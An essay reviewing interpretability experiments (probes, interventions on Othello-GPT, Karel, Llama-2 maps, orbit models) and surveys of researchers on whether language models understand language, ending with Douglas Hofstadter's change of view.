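Each layer of a network produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token of the text. A probe is a separate, much smaller program trained to extract one piece of information from that vector. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a text mentions a politician. The researcher runs many texts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and labels each text "politician" or "no politician". The researcher then trains the probe on most of these examples and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w · x + b, where x is the vector of activations and the vector w and the number b are learned in training. A positive result means "politician".

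If a probe does well on new texts, the activations contain the information in some form, or at least something correlated with it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, warn that a probe for politicians may instead detect "person" or "political" if the researcher chose the examples badly. A powerful probe could also learn to work out the answer itself, even if the activations held only a record of the words.

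Even when a model contains the information, it may not use it. Beckmann and Queloz compare this with a climate simulation that has no variable for jet streams. A classifier built with enough knowledge of meteorology could still find jet streams in the simulated winds, but nobody would say the simulation understands them.

Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing the activations and watching the output. A team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and set it to ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. A good test also needs controls, because almost any damage to a network changes its output somehow. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that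 a change alter the intended information without corrupting the rest, and that its effect differ from that of a random change.

Some researchers now include both tests in their definition of a world model. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts a model as having one only if researchers can recover a relevant property of the world from its activations and those activations also affect its predictions. A model can meet the first condition without the second, since according to *Lagged Coupling* (2026), representations become readable before they affect the model's predictions.

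### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment to use both tests is about Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

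Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists. They gave it neither the rules nor the board, and the 60 tokens that stood for squares didn't indicate where the squares were. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which was a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

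They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, little better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A probe that was a small neural network got the error down to 1.7%. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time, so it could not have computed the board by itself.

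For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked a square and repeatedly adjusted the activations x by the rule

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted, and α sets the size of each step. Once the probe read, say, black instead of white on that square, they let the network finish its prediction. They did this 2,000 times, and half of the cases used boards that no legal game could produce. If the network used the board, its predictions should now fit the altered one. On average they contained 0.12 errors for the possible boards and 0.06 for the impossible ones. Without the intervention, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59.

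Li has compared this to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two friends call out their moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves of its own, and the friends find seeds on its perch, arranged like their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The representation later turned out to be simpler than it first seemed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and could then recover the board state almost perfectly. Because the rules are the same for both players, a network that represents discs this way can use one set of calculations to predict either player's moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language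 models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

On a model-based account, this is strong evidence of understanding, at least of Othello. It also refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can do no more than store surface correlations. It has little bearing on the meaning-from-form argument, because nobody uses Othello moves to communicate. The closest comparison is Bender and Koller's Java test, in which a system is trained only on code and must then run it. Othello-GPT was trained only on moves and learned to work out their effects, which should make passing that test seem less hopeless. But every move in its training data was legal, and that provides information about the board, much as unit tests provide information about what a program does.

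### What a program does to a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran an experiment closer to the Java test. They used a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns left or right, and puts down or picks up markers. They trained a model on 500,000 random programs, each preceded by five pairs of grids that showed the world before and after the program ran, but not the steps in between. The trained model wrote a working program 92.4% of the time when given five new pairs of grids.

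While the model was writing, probes were used to predict the robot's position, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The linear probe reached 63.2% accuracy and the most powerful one 82.3%. Over the second half of training, these figures rose closely in step with the model's success at writing programs.

Jin and Rinard worried that the activations might contain only a list of the commands so far, and that the probe itself had learned what the commands do. So they gave the commands new meanings, such as making "turn right" mean "move", recalculated where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones. They were harder, and accuracy fell to 53.1% for the linear probe and 76.1% for the most powerful one. When Jin and Rinard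 swapped just left and right, the most powerful probe lost only 1.7 points.

These differences support their conclusion, but a probe that gets 76% with the wrong meanings can evidently compute much of the answer itself. Jin and Rinard call the test an intervention, but they changed only what the probe had to predict, not the model's activity, so the test doesn't show that the model uses its record of the robot to choose the next command. They also found signs that the model represented the robot's future states. However, their best probe was right 77.3% of the time for the state two commands ahead, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change.

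This experiment bears more directly on Bender and Koller's argument than the others do. They had conceded that unit tests could provide partial grounding if a developer built in the ability to interpret them. The pairs of grids were in effect unit tests, and the model learned to use them through ordinary next-token prediction, so Bender and Koller were wrong about what a developer would have to add. The result doesn't refute their main claim, which was about training data without such tests.

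### Maps and dates in Llama-2

Both of these networks learned from artificial data. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a family of models trained on ordinary text. They collected names of places in the world, the United States and New York City, along with historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They then trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of each place, and the date of every other item, from the activations at the end of the name.

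They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places in the world, 0.86 for the United States, and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. It was only 0.36 for New York, where many of the places were obscure. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a model could produce this result without a map if it represented only which country each place is in and the probe learned where the countries are. They therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on places in that country. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct location than the place being tested. Random guesses would score 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The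 probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had a map of its own and that the probe had memorized how to convert it into human coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark also ran a small test of whether models use these maps. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed it at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. This shows that the neuron can affect an answer about a date, but not that the model uses its maps. They conjecture that such representations belong to a larger model of the world.

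In 2026, *World Properties without World Models* argued that a probe's accuracy alone does not distinguish a map from word associations, even if the probe also works on individual places left out of its training. Places near each other tend to appear in similar texts, so word statistics alone reveal some geography. Language models do better than that baseline, and the paper doesn't claim that they lack internal models. It calls for tests that could distinguish the two, such as texts in which word associations suggest the wrong answer, as they might with Paris, Texas, or tests that leave whole groups out of training. Gurnee and Tegmark had already left out whole countries but considered the result only weak evidence.

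The paper's criticism weakens the case for a map, but it would not trouble Piantadosi and Hill much, since they think text is informative precisely because facts about the world shape which words people use together. Bender and Koller can reply that, even if the map is real, Gurnee and Tegmark, not the model, connected it to the Earth by supplying the true coordinates. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that text-trained models contain only a jumble of correlations, but it does not refute the meaning-from-form argument.

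### Good predictions of orbits, and bad physics

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, until it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to predict forces.

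Vafa and colleagues gave the model 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and trained it further, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't include distance. A comparison method given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time.

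They tested Othello in a similar way. After training networks on the game, they trained them further on small artificial tasks in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that had learned to base its answers on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different labels to lists that lead to different boards. On these two measures, where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that had not first been trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

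Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to output the whole board, and it often output a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It seems to have kept just enough information about the board to list the legal moves. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who tested whether a network uses the board to predict legal moves, the task it was trained on, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether it would use the board for a new task.

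In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to details of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

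What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force, so Liu and colleagues call these a Keplerian and a Newtonian world model. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy did not push it toward the Newtonian model. The Newtonian network could hardly predict well without computing the force, because a planet's next position depends on its last two positions and the force on it. All of this evidence comes from linear probes, which show that the force can be read from the network but don't show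 that the network uses it.

The orbit experiments show the contrast between LOOK-UP and EQUATION in real networks. On an ability-based account, Vafa and colleagues' network understands orbits well if the relevant ability is predicting positions, but badly if it is working out forces. On a model-based account, the network does not understand gravity, though Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network may understand ellipses. Neither paper tests the meaning-from-form argument, because the networks work with coordinates rather than words. But Vafa and colleagues show that nearly perfect prediction is weak evidence that a network has found the underlying law.

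### Three kinds of understanding, and a mixture of methods

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to mean grasping connections, and they use results like these to argue that language models understand in three ways. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, and responded most strongly only when the bridge was involved. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can include tracking changes, as Othello-GPT does. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one rule that produces them all.

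Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorized the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new ones right too.

The researchers took the network apart and found that it was using trigonometry. It turned each number a into an angle A = 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle goes round the circle. It then combined the angles A and B of the two numbers with the standard identity

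cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, it gave every possible answer c a score based on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 would score about 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore added up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scored highly on all of them. When the researchers disabled parts of the network, they could measure how well this method worked without the memorized sums, and how well the memorized sums worked without it.

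Large language models solve problems in messier ways. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 runs several calculations in parallel. One gives a rough total near 92, another gives an ending of 95, and a third gives a last digit of 5. Combined, they produce 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare the model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Some of the mechanisms apply a principle, while others are shortcuts or memorized text.

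A model can rely on the shortcuts even when it also has a better mechanism. Researchers have found a circuit that checks whether a syllogism is logically valid, but other circuits that respond to how plausible the statements sound can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that calls apples institutions than one that calls them fruits. This is close to Chen and colleagues' imaginary person who keeps misapplying Newton's law. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. They conclude that models have some understanding, but that a correct answer doesn't show whether understanding produced it.

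Their case against the view that models only count words is strong because it rests on several interventions as well as probes. The claim that this amounts to understanding depends on their starting point. Someone who thinks understanding requires perception or experience can accept every experiment and still reject the conclusion. Their clearest example of a principle comes from a tiny network with a single task, and the evidence from large models shows principles working alongside much else.

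### Whether the experiments changed anyone's mind

Li and colleagues, Jin and Rinard, and Gurnee and Tegmark all cite Bender and Koller for the view they are testing. None of them names a researcher who gave up that view because of such an experiment, and neither do Beckmann and Queloz in their review of the field. This is only weak evidence that the experiments persuaded few people, since researchers are more likely to announce a change of mind in an interview or an essay than in a technical paper.

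## Surveys of what researchers believe

Surveys include many researchers who have never written an essay about whether language models understand. Measuring a change in opinion, though, requires asking similar people the same question at least twice. Several surveys since 2020 have covered machine understanding or intelligence, but each used different questions. They are good evidence of how divided experts were at particular times, and much weaker evidence of how their views changed.

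### Philosophers on the Chinese room in 2020

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed professional philosophers in October and November 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3. Nearly 1,800 people completed the survey. One item in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* reads "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a summary on a personal blog, 67% answered "doesn't understand" and 18% "understands". These figures include people who only leaned towards an answer. PhilPapers put the question to a random sixth of the respondents and to anyone else who chose to answer extra questions, so some of those who answered it were volunteers.

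A clear majority, 67%, agreed with Searle about his own example, but it is hard to say what else they believed. The question doesn't specify whether "Chinese room" means the person inside or the whole system of person, rules and room, and according to the systems reply, the system understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. A philosopher can also agree with Searle about the room but reject his broader conclusion about all symbol manipulation, as Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi do. The question doesn't mention language models, so the result doesn't measure what philosophers believed about them.

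PhilPapers ran its first survey in 2009. In 2020 it repeated all 30 questions unaltered, to see how opinion had changed, and added 70 more. The Chinese room question was one of those added, so there is no earlier figure to compare its result with.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) copied the idea from the philosophers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, the survey that people cite most often in this debate. Julian Michael had written the 2020 essay on the octopus test. In May and June 2022, six months before ChatGPT, the team asked people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, whether they agreed with 32 statements on controversial subjects. Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement, which is why the project is called a metasurvey.

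The survey was completed by 480 people, but the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 people who met that standard, so about 5% of that group took part.

The 5% were volunteers, not a random sample. Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on Twitter and mailing lists, handed out stickers at a conference, and promised to give $10 to charity for each response. More than a third of the respondents heard about the survey on Twitter. People living in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the ACL's members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in universities.

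For each statement, people could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option. Anyone with even a slight preference was asked to pick a side, so "depends, leaning negative" counted as weak disagreement. People could also say that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to answer. The percentages leave those people out and count weak agreement as agreement. Michael and colleagues warn in the version published the following year that the totals probably include many people who do not hold the stated opinion strongly.

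### What the respondents were asked about understanding

In the survey, 51% of the NLP researchers who took a side agreed that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". People often cite this result as evidence that half of NLP researchers think language models understand language, but the statement was about what some model could do with enough resources, not about existing models.

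Someone who thought GPT-3 understood nothing could agree with this statement if they thought a larger model might one day understand a little. The statement is about what is possible in principle for models trained on text, not about any model that existed in 2022. People attribute to the respondents the belief that an existing text-only model already understood language. Anyone who believed that should have agreed with the statement, so at most 51% believed it, and the true share may have been far lower.

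The survey's own short labels make the mistake easy. Michael and colleagues summarize the statement as "LMs understand language", a label respondents never saw. The abstract on the paper's page in the ACL's online archive, which most readers see first, describes an even split on "whether language models understand language".

If the statement is read literally, the 49% who disagreed are more remarkable than the 51% who agreed, because they were denying that any model trained only on text, however large, could understand language in any non-trivial sense. That is a strong claim, close to Bender and Koller's in-principle claim. Some of them may not have meant it so strongly. Michael and colleagues suspect that people answered quickly and may have replaced hard questions with easier ones. Here, the easier question could have been whether the models they knew seemed to understand language.

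The survey did not define "understand" because Michael and colleagues expected any definition to provoke objections. They instead asked respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Two respondents could therefore have agreed about every fact and still given opposite answers, like the two scientists who disagree about LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Many respondents complained that this approach made the questions harder, but only 3–5% called any of them ill-posed.

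### Why people doubted, and what would persuade them

Another statement replaced the text-only model with a multimodal one, which might also learn from images, sensors, and data about a machine's own movements. Agreement rose to 67%, so at least 16% of respondents thought that a multimodal model could understand language but a text-only one could not. This is the view one would expect from people persuaded by Bender and Koller.

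A third of respondents rejected the multimodal statement. If everyone who accepted the text-only statement also accepted the multimodal one, about two-thirds of the 49% who rejected the text-only statement rejected both. Those people can't have objected only because the models lacked pictures or a body. The survey didn't ask for reasons, but some may have thought that understanding requires experience, or that this whole way of building machines was wrong.

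Only 36% agreed with the other statement, that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands language. At least 15% must therefore have believed that a text-only model could understand language but that no text-only test could measure how well. This combination fits a model-based account of understanding better than a simple ability-based one. If most NLP researchers thought in 2022 that good performance on text was not enough to measure understanding, better performance alone gave them little reason to change their minds.

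Respondents' views on understanding correlated with their views on what the models would achieve, though the questions are logically separate. Those who agreed with the text-only statement were more likely to see recent progress as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They were less likely to think that the field paid too much attention to scaling (−0.35). Michael and colleagues thought the pattern suggested a split between optimists and pessimists about language models, but they stressed that the correlations were weak to moderate and that individuals did not divide neatly into two camps.

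### Men and women, America and Europe

Although opinion was evenly split overall, it differed widely between groups. The text-only statement had the agreement of 58% of men and 37% of women, and of 61% of people living in the United States and 31% of those living in Europe. Men were also about twice as likely as women to think that text-only tests could measure understanding (43% to 21%). These differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance in who responded, but the survey cannot show what caused them. For example, men and women in NLP may work in different subfields, and Europe may have more linguists.

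The regional difference affects the headline figure because so many respondents were American. Weighting each region by its share of ACL members lowers the 51% to about 46%, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Michael and colleagues deliberately made no such correction. The survey had only about 26 respondents from Asia and the Pacific, who were probably not typical of researchers there, and giving them more weight would mostly amplify noise. Even a random sample of 327 people would have a margin of error of about five points either way. It is therefore safe to say that the field was deeply divided in 2022, but not that either side had a majority.

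### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

For each statement, respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, to estimate what share of their colleagues would agree. Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Some text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Some multimodal model could understand language | 67% | 60% |
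| Text-only tests can, in principle, measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will practically solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

The guess was almost exactly right for the text-only statement. Michael and colleagues take this to mean that researchers knew the question was controversial, and they advise authors not to treat either answer as settled.

The other rows make this less impressive. The average guess was between 47% and 49% for three of the four statements, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 51%. Michael and colleagues point out that people who have no idea tend to guess near the middle. Such guesses look accurate whenever the true figure is also near the middle. The higher guess for multimodal models shows that people weren't guessing blindly, but the roughly 4–5% who said they were completely confident had the largest average error,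 at about 21 points.

Respondents misjudged their colleagues most on the statement about scaling. They expected nearly half to believe that bigger versions of existing techniques would be enough, but only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the new, very large models did not reflect what most of the field thought. A researcher who followed that discussion would have overestimated support for scaling. Claims that "everyone" in the field has since changed their mind about understanding could easily be wrong in the same way if nobody has surveyed the field.

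### A survey about intelligence, two years after ChatGPT

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, of what researchers meant by "intelligence" and whether they thought language models had it. The 303 people who completed it worked most often in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics, but they also included psychologists, philosophers and others. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it. Many of them stopped right after the questions about themselves, perhaps because the next page asked them to specify what intelligence is.

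About 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models, such as ChatGPT, are intelligent, and 3% agreed strongly. When asked about future systems based on similar technology, about 40% agreed. Strong disagreement fell from 31% to 16%, though Højer and colleagues note that some people may have been reluctant to make a firm prediction.

The question applied only if current systems did not meet the respondent's criteria for intelligence, but 291 people answered it, nearly as many as the 300 who answered about current systems. The 40% must therefore include many people who already considered current systems intelligent, and it was only about 11 points higher than the share for current systems. Most respondents did not expect more progress of the same kind to change their answer.

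The doubters broadly agreed with everyone else about what intelligence requires. More than 80% of respondents chose each of generalization, adaptability and reasoning as a criterion, and 54% to 59% thought current systems lacked each one. When asked which of several creatures and machines were intelligent, nearly everyone chose adult humans. Chatbots based on language models ranked above the other machines and just above amoebas, but below ants.

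Opinions differed by career stage. About 77% of senior researchers denied that current systems are intelligent, while about 48% of postdoctoral researchers and 56% of students thought that they are. A survey taken only once can't show whether the younger researchers who thought so had changed their minds or had always held that view. If people who grew up with capable models keep entering the field and older sceptics retire, the share of researchers who think models are intelligent will rise even if no one changes their mind.

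Answers also varied by field. About 45% of respondents in cognitive science and in computational social science considered current systems intelligent, compared with about 27% of those who gave their main field as AI and 14% of computational linguists. The highest figure, 60%, was among researchers who study how people interact with computers, but there were only eight of them. Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups in their views on future systems.

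People who work in AI were among the most sceptical. Højer and colleagues found that working in the field doesn't necessarily mean wanting to build intelligent machines. Only 16% of all respondents gave that as a research goal, and they were more likely than others to say that current systems are intelligent. They may have chosen the goal because they thought it achievable, or they may have come to see intelligence in what they were trying to build. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

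### Whether opinion about understanding changed after 2022

Højer and colleagues also asked respondents to tick which of 13 possible criteria of intelligence current systems lack. Only 36% ticked "language understanding", which a note told them to define for themselves. Højer and colleagues found this surprising, given how many papers in the field argue that the models rely on surface patterns. They write that the number "indicates a change since 2022", when the Metasurvey found researchers evenly split on whether models understand language.

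These two surveys don't show that opinion moved that way, though it may well have. The Metasurvey asked whether some text-only model could understand language, while Højer and colleagues asked what current systems lack. They describe the earlier question as whether text-only models "could be said to" understand, which turns a statement about a possible future model into one about models in general. Many readers of the Metasurvey make the same mistake. The respondents also differed, since Højer and colleagues included neuroscientists and psychologists, and their results show how much answers vary by field.

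The format is an even bigger problem, because leaving a box empty is not the same as saying that the models have that ability. Of the 298 people who answered, about 107 ticked language understanding and about 191 did not. Some of the 191 no doubt thought that the models understand language. Others may have been unsure, thought that understanding comes in degrees, or ticked only the few gaps they considered most important. The answers are therefore compatible with any share of believers from 0%, if none of the 191 thought that current models understand language, to 64%, if all of them did.

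The same list included embodiment, defined as being situated in a physical environment. ChatGPT has no body, but 47% of respondents left that box empty, and they can hardly all have thought that it has one. Suppose that respondents who believed language understanding was missing ticked its box only 53% of the time, the rate at which respondents ticked the box for embodiment. The 36% who ticked it would then imply that about 68% (0.36 ÷ 0.53) believed it was missing, which is more doubt than in 2022. This calculation is only an illustration, because far fewer people considered embodiment relevant to intelligence than understanding (23% against 57%), and they may have been more careful about the criteria they cared about. But it shows how much the result depends on how empty boxes are interpreted.

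The limits for 2022 are just as wide. At most 51% of respondents could consistently have thought that an existing text-only model understood language, and possibly almost nobody did. So the figures don't establish whether belief that current models understand language rose or fell between the two surveys. It could have risen from almost nothing to 64%, or fallen from 51% to nothing.

The comparison also depends on which 2022 figure is used. By late 2024 ChatGPT could take in images as well as text, so the statement about multimodal models is arguably the closer match. In 2022, 33% rejected that statement, compared with 36% in the later survey, so by this measure doubt has hardly changed.

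Højer and colleagues' figure for intelligence can't be used as a measure of views on understanding either. About 71% of respondents denied that current systems are intelligent, but only 36% ticked language understanding as missing. At least 35% therefore denied that the systems are intelligent without ticking language understanding. These people evidently meant different things by the two words, or they had other reasons for leaving the box empty.

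### The AAAI survey and the prospects of scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in universities, 19% were in corporate research and about 20% were students (AAAI, 2025). Just over half were in North America. The result that received the most attention was that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding more computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI (TechSpot, *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*).

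The 76% figure reflects a forecast about a method, not an opinion on whether the models understand. A researcher could think that ChatGPT understands a good deal of English and still expect AGI to require new ideas. Comparing the 76% with the Metasurvey's finding that only 17% had faith in scaling doesn't show whether doubts about scaling changed, because the Metasurvey's question concerned solving the practical problems of NLP, not reaching AGI, and allowed for a century of growth in computing power. The 76% may also represent fewer people than it seems to, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Only slightly more than 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning.

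Those questions also asked what a process must be like to count as reasoning. Most respondents required that it be able to incorporate knowledge (77.5%) and that it be explainable (72.5%). Only 37.4% required that its results be guaranteed correct, and only 23.7% that it use a formal system. Most respondents therefore had a concept of reasoning that a language model could satisfy even if it sometimes made mistakes. They were still far from confident in language models, since nearly 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit symbols and rules, as most AI did before neural networks became dominant.

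AAAI published its report in March 2025, so its respondents, like those of Højer and colleagues, answered before language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad later that year and moved on to mathematical research in 2026. Citing these surveys as the opinion of researchers in 2026 assumes that these advances did not change researchers' views.

### No repeat of the 2022 statement

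Michael and colleagues described the Metasurvey as an initial study and mentioned future surveys in their invitation, which is preserved in LINGUIST List's *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*. As of December 2026, however, nobody appears to have published a new survey of the field that includes the same statement about text-only models, so there is no direct measurement of how the 51% has changed.

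To compare 2009 with 2020, the PhilPapers survey kept the wording of the old questions and used only answers from departments like those in the first survey, because the full 2020 group was much broader. A repeat of the Metasurvey could likewise keep its questions and compare only researchers with ACL papers, although many people who now work on language models may never publish one.

Even a perfect repeat of the survey would leave out some of what people want to know. Few of the leading models now learn from text alone, so the statement describes a kind of system that researchers have less and less reason to think about. A repeat would also miss the change of mind of a researcher who thought in 2022 that some future model could understand language and has since decided that today's models do, because that researcher would agree with the statement both times.

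## Researchers who say they changed their minds

Some researchers have said publicly that they changed their minds about language models. A reversal is well documented if the researcher made dated statements before and after it and gave a reason for the change. It must also be clear what the change was about: whether current models understand, whether a system trained on text ever could, or what models will be able to do.

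The earlier statement matters because people misremember what they used to think. Once they know how things turned out, they may remember having half expected it, or they may tell a conversion story that exaggerates how wrong they were. To show a change of mind, the two statements also have to be about the same thing. A researcher who said in 2020 that GPT-3 understood nothing and in 2026 that Claude understands a good deal may have applied the same standard to two very different programs.

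### Douglas Hofstadter before ChatGPT

One of the most discussed reversals is Douglas Hofstadter's. He is an American cognitive scientist whose 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is about how a mind can arise from parts that have none, and it drew many people into AI research. Hofstadter never thought that machines were incapable of thought. He regards the brain as a very complex machine, and he counted Searle among his opponents. But he doubted that thinking machines would arrive soon or that they could be simple. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Hofstadter wrote that he still did not expect full human intelligence from anything much simpler in design than a human brain.

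In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. Deep Blue proved him wrong, winning mainly by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong". This well-documented reversal was about what machines could do, and it did not lead him to credit Deep Blue with understanding. He decided that chess was more mechanical than people had realized.

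In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, a 2022 essay for The Economist, Hofstadter described putting absurd questions to GPT-3 with a colleague, David Bender. The program answered them confidently, and he concluded that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes", only a huge amount of absorbed text. He allowed that a system that could also see, hear and act might eventually form flexible concepts and recognize an absurd question. To be conscious, it would have to know itself as well as people know themselves, which he calls a "strange loop". He thought this was at least decades away, but cautioned that his record of predicting the future was unimpressive.

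### What Hofstadter said in the summer of 2023

A year later, in a podcast interview posted on 29 June 2023, Hofstadter said it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". Programs had beaten the best players at chess and then Go, and later programs could translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. He had once thought that a machine with anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Now part of him expected AI to eclipse people in five years, part of him expected it in twenty, and part of him had no idea (The Decoder, *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"*, 2023). He did not think AI had eclipsed people yet, because the programs still made too many mistakes.

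Hofstadter also thought he had been wrong about how such a machine would have to be built. Inside a language model, signals pass through the layers in one direction, from input to output. He had made loops central to his account of the self, and he said he would never have expected deep thinking from a one-way network and called himself naive for this. This is the closest he came to changing his view of what is possible in principle, but it doesn't affect Bender and Koller's argument, which is about what a network learns from rather than how it is designed.

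He may have conceded more than he needed to. A model adds each token it produces to its input before computing the next one. During a long answer, it therefore processes its own earlier words hundreds of times, which is a kind of loop.

In a phone call with David Brooks, Hofstadter came closest to saying that the models understand. Brooks wrote about the call in The New York Times on 13 July. Hofstadter has long held that thinking means finding the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. For example, if a columnist hears that a friend didn't read the latest column and replies that the friend wasn't supposed to read it anyway, most listeners will think of sour grapes. According to Brooks, Hofstadter said that AI could not reliably do this sort of thing two years earlier but now did it all the time, and asked how anyone could then deny that it understood.

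This is an argument from the models' abilities, and its conclusion is very different from the 2022 essay's. But the essay was about GPT-3, and Hofstadter could still believe that GPT-3 had no concepts. The words about understanding are also Brooks's paraphrase. In the direct quotations, Hofstadter talked about his fear and his belief that people would soon have to accept that the machines had some degree of consciousness.

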